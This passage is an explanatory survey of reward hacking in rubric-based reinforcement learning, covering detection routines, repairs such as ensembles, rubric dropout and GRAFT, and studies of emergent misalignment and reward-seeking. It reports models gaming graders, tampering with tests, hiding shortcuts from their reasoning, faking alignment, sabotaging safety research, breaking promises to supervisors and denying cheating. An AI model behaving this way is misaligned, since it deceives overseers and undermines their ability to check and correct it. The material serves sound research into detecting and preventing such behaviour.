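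| Average rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Base policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid, such as false statements. During training, the share of wanted content that the answers included rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of faults they avoided fell from 52% to 50%. Average length grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As answers to a given prompt included more of the wanted content, they also made more false claims, because they made more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were false stayed about the same.

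The policy's HealthBench score rose by about half despite this decline in quality, probably because HealthBench also puts most of its weight (76%) on content that should be present. An outside benchmark can therefore confirm a false improvement if its rubrics have the same omissions as those used in training.

The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the reversal, because judges had to mark a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The preference for the base policy was also much weaker on HealthBench's own questions. The base policy won 57% of the comparisons that had a clear majority there, and the trained policy's overall rating was only 0.24 points lower.

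Even so, *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a still stronger reversal. It used the same base model, medical dataset and instructions for judging without a rubric, but a different training judge. The trained policy won only 10.6% of comparisons with the base policy, and 22.1% on HealthBench. The paper describes a rubric score as measuring recall without precision, because it counts how much of the wanted content appears but not how much of the answer is necessary and correct.

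### Omissions or addition

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that omissions are only part of the explanation. In its experiments, training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised the model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

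The proposed cause is that easy points make up for a missed decision, the same kind of offsetting seen with the carpet rubric. To test this, the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss without rewording any criterion. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it.

They also measured this incentive before training, by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer can run this test in an afternoon, and a reward that falls so little when the main advice is left out is unsafe to optimise.

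Judge models can disagree when they compare answers without the rubric. In science, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answer in 90% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 1%. Both chose the trained model's answers more often in dialogue and writing, so optimising against a rubric doesn't make answers worse in every field.

These studies suggest three comparisons for finding why a score is misleading. Changing the judge while keeping the rubric exposes marking errors. Keeping the judge but removing the rubric exposes what the rubric leaves out. Keeping the criteria but changing how their points are combined shows how much harm comes from letting a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another.

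### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when gaming begins, so nobody can tell whether a detector found it in time. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by adding a known bias to the reward. An ordinary judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and a second judge added 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature: particular words, a warm closing, a fixed three-part format or praise of the response itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on medical questions and, separately, on general instructions, for eight runs in total.

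The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of them. Wang and colleagues dated the onset to the first step at which the feature was common among the highest-scoring responses and the bonus had noticeably widened the gap between the biased and ordinary scores. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the onset step that came up most often.

| Feature and task | Onset (step) | Odds ratio with good answers |
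|---|---|---|
| Warm closing, medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words, medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format, instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any gaming. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones. Self-praise was slow to appear, probably because training for quality discouraged it at first. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that gaming can still start after a few hundred steps without any sign of it. Once gaming began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every run except the one with the three-part format, which was hard for the model to produce.

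The damage was sometimes severe. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues then tested detectors that were given the prompts, responses and total scores but not the bonus. Their own detector, a language-model agent that could search the logs and run calculations, found the gaming in all six runs, and its estimate of when the gaming began was off by 20 steps on average. It cost about five cents a run. General coding agents also found the gaming in all six runs, but their estimates were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 checkpoints and judged each checkpoint separately, missed the gaming in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help.

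The successful searches compared early and late responses to find a suspicious feature, measured its frequency at widely spaced checkpoints, then closely read the responses around the point where it rose. One agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and placed the onset at step 631, when it was actually at step 116. All the test runs contained gaming, so the results don't show how often these detectors would raise a false alarm. The planted features were also easy to see in the text, unlike a subtle medical error.

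### A monitoring routine

Before training, the developer sets aside a few hundred prompts, some from a different source than the training prompts, and records the base policy's results on every measure below.

1. **Every 20 to 25 steps**, plot the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score for the same responses and rubrics. Also plot the share of criteria that only the training judge credits.
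2. **Every 100 steps**, have at least two judges from different companies compare the policy's answers with the base policy's without seeing the rubric. Have people check a sample, particularly where the judges disagree.
3. **At every checkpoint**, plot response length, the number of claims and the frequency of any suspicious feature among the highest-scoring responses.
4. **Every 50 steps, and whenever a curve bends**, read the highest-scoring responses next to earlier answers to the same prompts.

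The stronger judge need not add much to the cost of judging. If each training step uses 128 prompts with 16 responses each, the training judge marks 51,200 responses in 25 steps. If the stronger judge costs 20 times as much per response, having it mark 300 responses adds about 12%.

Monitoring output length alone can miss gaming. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true score a program can compute exactly. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to identify which of ten features had led an access-control program to allow or block a request. The proxy checked only whether the listed features were enough to settle the decision, so listing extra ones carried no penalty. The proxy score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The average number of features listed rose from 6.0 to 7.5, but the explanations got shorter, from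 65 words to 57.

In the same study, among scorers with the same amount of error in ranking responses, those that gave too much credit did more harm than those that gave too little. The size of the difference was uncertain when the researchers repeated the experiment with other software, but the finding is still a good reason to plot undeserved credit separately from wrongly withheld credit.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Action |
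|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's falls | Marking errors | Stop, and restore the copy from the stronger judge's peak |
| Both rubric scores rise, but judges without the rubric increasingly prefer the base policy | Omissions, or criteria that offset one another | Stop, and have people confirm the decline |
| All scores rise, but one feature spreads quickly | Possibly early gaming | Pause and read samples |
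| The training judge's score is stuck near its maximum | The score no longer separates responses | Stop unless an independent measure is still improving |

Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge can't produce the first pattern, since it would only shift that judge's whole curve up or down. But a bias that depends on the response could. For example, a stronger judge that disliked long answers would give lower and lower marks to a policy whose answers kept getting longer, even if they were also getting better. So the developer needs to read samples before blaming the policy.

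Training loss is a poor basis for deciding when to stop a run. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for ending runs automatically. A rule that stopped a run when its loss levelled off caught only 38% of the runs with gaming and also stopped 25% of the healthy ones. A rule based on a separate evaluation stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped involved gaming.

One lower reading from the stronger judge isn't enough reason to stop a run. If the change in score on individual prompts has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average change over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 0.012, so a fall of 0.01 between two checkpoints could easily be chance. If the next two readings are lower still while the training judge's score keeps rising, the developer should stop the run.

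## Repairing a metric that is being gamed

Restoring an earlier copy of the policy undoes the damage but leaves the flaw in the metric, so another run on the same reward will probably end the same way. The developer can repair the scorer, change how its scores become a reward, or change what the policy learns from responses that a detector flags. None of these remedies works in every case, and some repairs have made outputs worse.

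### Several reward models in place of one

Reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points tend to agree on ordinary responses and disagree on strange ones. Developers can use this disagreement by scoring each response with a group of such models, called an ensemble. Suppose three reward models score an ordinary answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a bizarre one 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. The bizarre answer has the higher average (1.1 against 1.0) but the lower minimum (0.1 against 0.9). Training on the lowest score, or on the average minus a penalty for disagreement, will favour the ordinary answer.

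*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested both rules in Gao and colleagues' synthetic setup, with and without wrong labels on a quarter of the comparisons. The rules practically eliminated overoptimisation under best-of-n sampling and reduced it under reinforcement learning, where adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering the gold score.

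Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. Their ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But policies still gamed the ensembles wherever all the members made similar mistakes. If every member overrates long answers, a padded answer scores too high even when only the lowest score counts. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed to score each response.

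### Searching for errors in advance

When reward models make the same errors, the developer needs examples that reveal them. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (2025) describes REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to guide decoding towards responses that the model scores wrongly. The developer adds these responses to the training data and retrains the model. On two public datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness, this made reward models more robust without worsening their ordinary scores. But REFORM can correct only the errors its search finds, and a long training run may reach others.

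Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, apply a similar idea to rubrics written by language models. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats two steps before training begins:

1. One model writes a response that is meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious flaw. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the response full marks and a separate model confirms that the flaw is real and important.
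2. Another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the response got full marks. The repaired rubric also checks for that error. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

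The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs, counting how often a rubric gave the better response the higher score.

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Revised after a model described possible flaws | 71.7% |
| Revised after a model wrote responses with no deliberate flaws | 72.8% |
| Best earlier method | 74.0% |
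| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Describing possible flaws without writing a response that contains them helped little. On one set it made the rubrics worse than the originals, perhaps because the new criteria penalised valid answers. Longer rubrics didn't cause the gain, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

The researchers then used the rubrics to train three policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On the other two, the best earlier method had a marginally higher win rate, but RubricArmor led once the comparison controlled for length and style. The researchers regard this as indirect evidence of less gaming.

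RubricArmor counts a flawed response as a successful attack only if it gets full marks, but a response can do harm with a lower score. The answer that recommends bleach for a wool carpet wouldn't count, even though it outscores a short, safe answer. The system also depends on a model to confirm each flaw, and that model's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

Some errors require new instructions to the judge rather than new criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could give such responses high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers regraded suspicious responses with a judge instructed to disregard these claims and quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A developer could use the same instructions during training, though the verdicts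 would be longer.

If a developer adds a penalty for each new trick, some penalties may overlap and punish the same behaviour several times. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives this as a reason to keep the list short, and uses a language model to reject any proposed penalty that an existing one already covers.

### Closing leaks in the environment

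Sometimes the scorer works correctly but the environment contains the answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that recovered finished solutions from a project's version history, leftover build files and caches. In one early run, agents did this in 12% of all attempts at one set of tasks and in 43% of the rewarded attempts. Rewarding those attempts trained the policy to look for the answer.

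The researchers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files from tampering. They also found that reward had repeatedly collapsed on another set of tasks, partly because a lenient judge penalised invalid tool calls too lightly. They tightened the checks, shortened the attempts and ended any attempt with zero reward as soon as the agent made a malformed call. Training then stayed stable for the next 100 steps. Cursor similarly fixed its problem with invalid tool calls by correcting how the system counted them.

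Removing a leak is safer than penalising its use, because a policy penalised for using a leaked file can learn to disguise that use.

### Dropping part of the rubric at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang and colleagues, August 2026) instead omits a random subset of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step. The rewards for all responses to a prompt in that step use the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

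Suppose one step leaves out the carpet rubric's criterion on professional cleaning. The sentence about calling a cleaner then earns no points, so the four answers used earlier to illustrate GRPO score 11, 11, 7 and 9 instead of 11, 14, 10 and 9. The answer that recommends bleach falls from third place to last.

Averaged over many steps, dropout doesn't change the criteria's relative weights, so any benefit must come from the variation between steps. Suppose two responses are each 6 points ahead of the rest of their group, one because of a single criterion worth 6 points and the other because of six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, the first response loses its whole lead half the time, but the second does so only once in 64 steps on average. Training would then reinforce broad improvements more steadily than single tricks. Yang and colleagues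 offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The table gives the scores that the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave an 8-billion-parameter policy on separate test questions.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
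| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the policy trained without dropout scored 67.5 at its peak, 10 points higher than the later average with 50% dropout. A developer with a good enough judge to find the peak would do better to stop there than to add dropout and keep training.

Dropout rates between 30% and 50% gave most of the benefit. At 60%, the medical score fell to 27.7, below the score without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything important. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which responses differed most gave an even lower score, 27.0.

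The medical gains could be due to chance, because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. They repeated one medical run, which trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with 50% dropout, and it averaged 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second. The policy trained without dropout averaged 23.2. The larger policy's science gains of 6 to 7 points are well above the 3.1-point difference between the two dropout runs.

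Rubrics often state one requirement in two ways. Independent dropout at a 50% rate removes both versions only about a quarter of the time, so Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in the comparisons they report. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from repeated runs in the medical setting, where independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

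### Limits in place of weights

With dropout, the reward is still a sum of points, so a policy can raise it through whichever part is easiest to improve. For example, if the reward is a score for detail plus a score for correctness, a policy that raises detail from 0.3 to 0.9 earns a higher reward even if correctness falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to prevent this. It assumes that each component score tracks quality only up to a certain level, and sets limits to keep each score within that range. In the example, a limit of 0.6 on the detail score would remove the incentive to add detail beyond that point, so the policy could increase its reward only by being correct. The constraints gave better results than a fixed sum of the scores.

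The developer still has to use gold scores to find the limits. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the useful range of one score depends on how it correlates with the others, so testing each score separately isn't enough.

No formula can discourage a fault that the reward leaves out. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes repairs to the reward for a customer-support agent. The original reward balanced precision, the share of a reply's claims that were correct, against coverage of what the reply should contain.

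| Main reward | Treatment of broken rules | Replies with hallucinations | Replies matching the customer's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and coverage balanced | None | 26.7% | 60.2% |
| Precision and coverage balanced | Reward multiplied by a compliance factor | 17.2% | 59.1% |
| More weight on precision | Reward multiplied by a compliance factor | 12.3% | 60.5% |
| More weight on precision | Weighted checks | 8.1% | 70.5% |

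Adding the compliance factor reduced hallucinations the most. The judge that measured hallucinations already counted violations such as telling an invited customer about the inviter's bonus, but the original reward did not explicitly penalise them. The compliance factor multiplied the reward by $0.4 + 0.6g$, where $g$ is a judge's score for how well the reply followed the agent's rules, so a reply with $g = 0$ still kept 40% of its reward.

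The weighted checks did better than the factor, but this doesn't show that weights are better in general. The developers also added a separate penalty for failing to address the customer's intent, which probably explains much of the improvement in the last column.

### Confining what the policy learns from flagged responses

A developer with a detector for gaming can discard the responses it flags or subtract points from their rewards. But either approach can train the policy to game the reward in ways that the detector misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem and proposes an alternative called GRAFT.

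In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers into an arithmetic expression that equalled a given value. It returned a solution and a test in code, and earned the full reward if the solution passed that test. The model could cheat by returning a test that always passed, by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The detector caught every test that always passed but missed the other two tricks.

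When the researchers penalised flagged responses, the policy stopped writing tests that always passed and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of its responses. A developer who relied on the detector would have concluded that the gaming had ended.

GRAFT uses the detector to decide which parameters to update and leaves the reward unchanged:

1. Freeze the original model and add two sets of new parameters, called "retain" and "forget".
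2. Have the policy write responses with both sets active. Use unflagged responses to update both sets, and flagged ones to update only the forget set.
3. At the same time, train the retain set alone on similar tasks that offer no opportunity to cheat.
4. After training, remove the forget set.

Since a flag doesn't lower the reward, the policy has no incentive to avoid detection. With both sets of parameters active, up to 38% of its responses contained tests that always passed. Removing the forget set reduced gaming of every kind to nearly zero. On a version of the task that made cheating impossible, the policy's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The choice of which parameters to update was essential, because when every response updated both sets, removing the forget set still left gaming in about 22% of responses.

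The undetected tricks never became common in this experiment, probably because the detected one already earned the full reward. That explanation doesn't cover some of the researchers' smaller tasks. In one, a model with 135 million parameters answered simple questions and earned a bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the detector missed "indeed". When detected words were penalised, the policy consistently wrote "indeed", as in "A banana is indeed yellow". GRAFT suppressed both the detected and the undetected words, although in some of these tasks the policy kept using undetected tricks during training. The researchers have only limited evidence for why GRAFT worked in those tasks.

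GRAFT is far from proven for a commercial chatbot. The reinforcement-learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, single-response tasks, and simple rule-based detectors. A test with a 32-billion-parameter model used supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples instead, with one run per method. Ward and colleagues didn't test language-model judges as detectors. They chose tasks in which penalties backfire and didn't estimate how common such tasks are.

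GRAFT can also fail outright if the policy comes to game the reward in every response, because there are then no good responses to learn from. Useful skills can end up in the forget set and disappear with it. The method also needs a detector that catches at least some gaming. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version that needs no labelled examples, but this version suppressed only about 63% of the gaming.

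A detector with fewer blind spots would make penalties safer. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes a detector that uses a model's internal activity instead of its text and that flagged most of the tokens labelled as gaming, with few false alarms. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because a judge found reasoning about exploits in 10 of the 14 flagged responses that fixed rules had classed as honest.

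### Repairs that move the problem

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows how one repair can lead to another problem. A policy answered questions using retrieved passages and was rewarded for the share of its sentences that a checker judged to be supported by those passages. It could easily raise that share by copying sentences from the passages. A KL penalty kept copying at the base policy's level, but refusals more than doubled, and the answers became shorter and less informative. A penalty on copying made the policy decline most questions.

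All the standard methods in *Copying Is Not Grounding* raised the reward, but two judges that compared whole answers preferred none of the resulting policies to the base policy. The paper's own method credits a sentence only if the passages support it, the policy didn't copy it, and it adds information that isn't in the question. Together, these conditions block copying, refusing and writing empty sentences. The judges preferred this method's answers to those of every other trained policy, but rated them only about as good as the base policy's. A developer in this position might do better to release the base policy.

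A penalty can also hide gaming from the developer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning. Developers read that reasoning to find gaming, so penalising it weakens one of their ways of checking whether a repair has worked.

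These failures have a common cause. A penalty lowers the reward for one behaviour, and training then favours whichever remaining behaviour has the highest reward, which may not be the one the developer wants. Suppose that an honest answer receives an average reward of 0.6, a copied answer 0.9 and a refusal 0.7. Subtracting 0.5 for copying lowers its reward to 0.4, which leaves refusal with the highest reward. The policy will favour honest answers only if the developer also lowers the reward for refusing below 0.6 or raises the reward for honest answers above 0.7. In Google's run, the penalty applied to mentioning a shortcut, so the model wasn't penalised for shortcuts it didn't mention.

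Before adding a penalty, the developer should list the other ways to get a high score and estimate what each would score after the change. During the next run, the developer should measure how often each one occurs.

### An order for trying remedies

Repairs that remove the cause of gaming should come before those that punish its symptoms, and cheap repairs before expensive ones.

1. Restore the copy of the policy from the gold score's peak. If it is good enough to release, stop there. A smaller KL budget may be all that the next run needs.
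2. Look for leaks and accounting errors, such as answers left in the environment or failed attempts missing from the training data. These faults are often cheap to fix, and fixing them leaves less to exploit.
3. Repair the scorer. For a rubric, use a stronger judge, require quoted evidence, and test the criteria with deliberately flawed answers. For a reward model, label the current policy's highest-scoring responses and retrain.
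4. Change how the scores combine. Set limits on scores that are useful only up to a point, and use a veto for faults that no amount of good content should excuse. Rubric Dropout is worth trying here because it costs almost nothing, though it doesn't replace stopping in time.
5. Use an ensemble if the reward models disagree about the responses that game the score. If they agree, collect different labels instead.
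6. Penalise flagged responses only if the fault remains after these steps. Keep a second detector, one that works differently, out of training to check for gaming that the first one misses. Treat GRAFT as an experiment, and leave the model's written reasoning out of the reward.

After each change, the developer should restart training from a copy of the policy saved before the gaming began, since a policy that has already learned a trick may keep using it under the new reward. Testing one repair at a time takes more training runs, but the developer can tell which one worked.

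## Checking what else the model learns from a flawed score

After repairing a metric, a developer still needs to find out what the policy learned from the flawed version. The policy may have picked up only a superficial habit, like the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models. Or it may have learned to look for whatever a grader rewards, or begun to misbehave on tasks unrelated to the flawed score.

| What the policy learned | Sign | Check |
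|---|---|---|
| A surface tic | A word or format spreads to unrelated answers | Count it on prompts from outside the training set |
| A search for what the grader wants | Behaviour follows the model's beliefs about the grader | Change those beliefs and compare the outputs |
| Broader misconduct | Deception or sabotage on tasks unlike the training tasks | Test copies saved before and after the gaming began |

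### From fooling tests to wider misconduct

The main evidence for broader misconduct comes from a study that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks whose tests could be fooled, and gave the models hints about how to do it. The models learned to cheat, and in separate evaluations they also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces misconduct in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the study and reproduces its main result on an open model.

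Jose and Stastny used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong test cases, so that a correct program would fail. The prompt mentioned tricks such as ending the program before any test ran, or writing the expected outputs into the code. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO for only 24 steps. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, nearly every response cheated by the end.

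An automated auditor tested the model for wider effects in 101 scenarios, and a judge scored the transcripts for eight kinds of misconduct. Two other scenarios, adapted from Anthropic's study, gave the model a chance to undermine a planned monitoring system or to invent an accusation against a colleague. The average of the ten scores rose at about the point in training when the model began to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and closing the loopholes in the tasks also kept misconduct down.

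The most reliable remedy Anthropic tried was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. Jose and Stastny confirmed this with a prompt that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still cheated, but its misconduct score was about the same as for models that had never learned to cheat. However, they cite another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

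### Why permission can change the lesson

Inoculation prompting may work because permission changes what cheating implies about the model. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model writes as an obedient character 99% of the time and as a deceitful one 1% of the time. Without permission, the obedient character cheats on 1% of tasks and the deceitful one on 80%. By Bayes' rule, the deceitful character's share of the cheating responses is

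$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 45\%.$$

If the prompt permits cheating, the obedient character might cheat on 70% of tasks, and the deceitful character's share of the cheating falls to about 1%. Training makes the rewarded responses more likely, along with whatever tendencies produced them, so rewarding cheating strengthens deceit unless the prompt permits it, in which case it mostly strengthens obedience. Real models don't contain two separate characters, but the example shows how a model can learn different things from the same cheating. GRAFT, by contrast, is meant to confine what the model learns from cheating to parameters that the developer can remove.

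Inoculation prompting doesn't stop the cheating and can speed it up. The cheating may also continue when the prompt is left out after training, since the goblin metaphors spread well beyond the prompt under which OpenAI had rewarded them. A developer who knows where a loophole is should therefore close it. Inoculation is more useful against loopholes that the developer suspects but can't find, although Jose and Stastny cite evidence that complex faults need more specific prompts.

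The researchers also tried giving the permission before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a way to help developers find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke more favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs with neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. If the documents made no difference, the four highest scores would all come from the runs that used them only once in 126 times. The documents alone had raised the score on the monitoring scenario, but the difference remained when the researchers left that scenario out.

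A developer therefore can't use a model's stated opinion of cheating to predict how training will change the model. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because the documents had to override an existing link between cheating and misconduct. When they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views that the model had no prior reason to associate with it, the models that learned to cheat adopted those views.

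### Measuring a search for the grader's approval

A policy can also learn to look for whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is gaming the score but may not be reward-seeking, and a reward-seeking model can behave as intended as long as the grader rewards the right things.

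To expose the difference, the researchers gave models false beliefs that set the grader against someone else. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which OpenAI's grader prefers double quotes in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotes. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then counted how often each copy used double quotes. If $R_G$ is the rate when the grader prefers them and $R_L$ is the rate when the leadership does, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

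$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_G}{1-R_G} - \ln\frac{R_L}{1-R_L}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model's choices favour the grader. The documents have to describe both parties, because in early trials models that learned one party's preference responded as if the others shared it. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, since a model may recognise such a prompt as a test and choose whatever it predicts the testers want.

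The researchers checked the measure on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases. For the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, which the researchers attribute partly to weak training of that model.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning run that built the capabilities of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader over each of the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. The growth was clear on short Python problems but mixed on some longer tasks.

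Another experiment used documents about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, and $\Delta$ is calculated from the two rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
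| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% doesn't show that the documents made it dishonest. The 9% suggests that this model would keep its word mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Training a model to cheat also increased reward-seeking, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5.

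The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so these results don't describe the product OpenAI released. The researchers also limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. They can't rule out that other differences between the sets of documents favoured one party, and on some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had learned from the documents.

Reading a model's written reasoning is easier than fine-tuning pairs of copies, but it misses some cases. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Training can also remove mentions of the grader from the reasoning while leaving the behaviour in place, as Google's accidental penalty did.

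### Cheating rates in the newest models

Despite these findings, some of the newest models cheat very little in tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated while acting as agents on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. For example, one agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

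The table combines information from Gray Swan's page with figures from its test that InternetUA reported in a Ukrainian news article, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
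| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are averages over 25 scenarios, so a model would score 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A developer needs the results for each scenario to distinguish the two cases, because the first model has a specific fault to find and repair, while the second is slightly unreliable everywhere.

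Rates from earlier in the year were often much higher. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one set of programming tasks. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most denied it.

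Differences between tests make it hard to say how much has changed. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, found no cheating by the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the highest rate among 13 models was only 13.9%. Cheating rates also depend on the instructions models receive. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% by forbidding it in increasingly strict terms. But four models cheated more under some of these instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

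### A better aim or a better fit to the test

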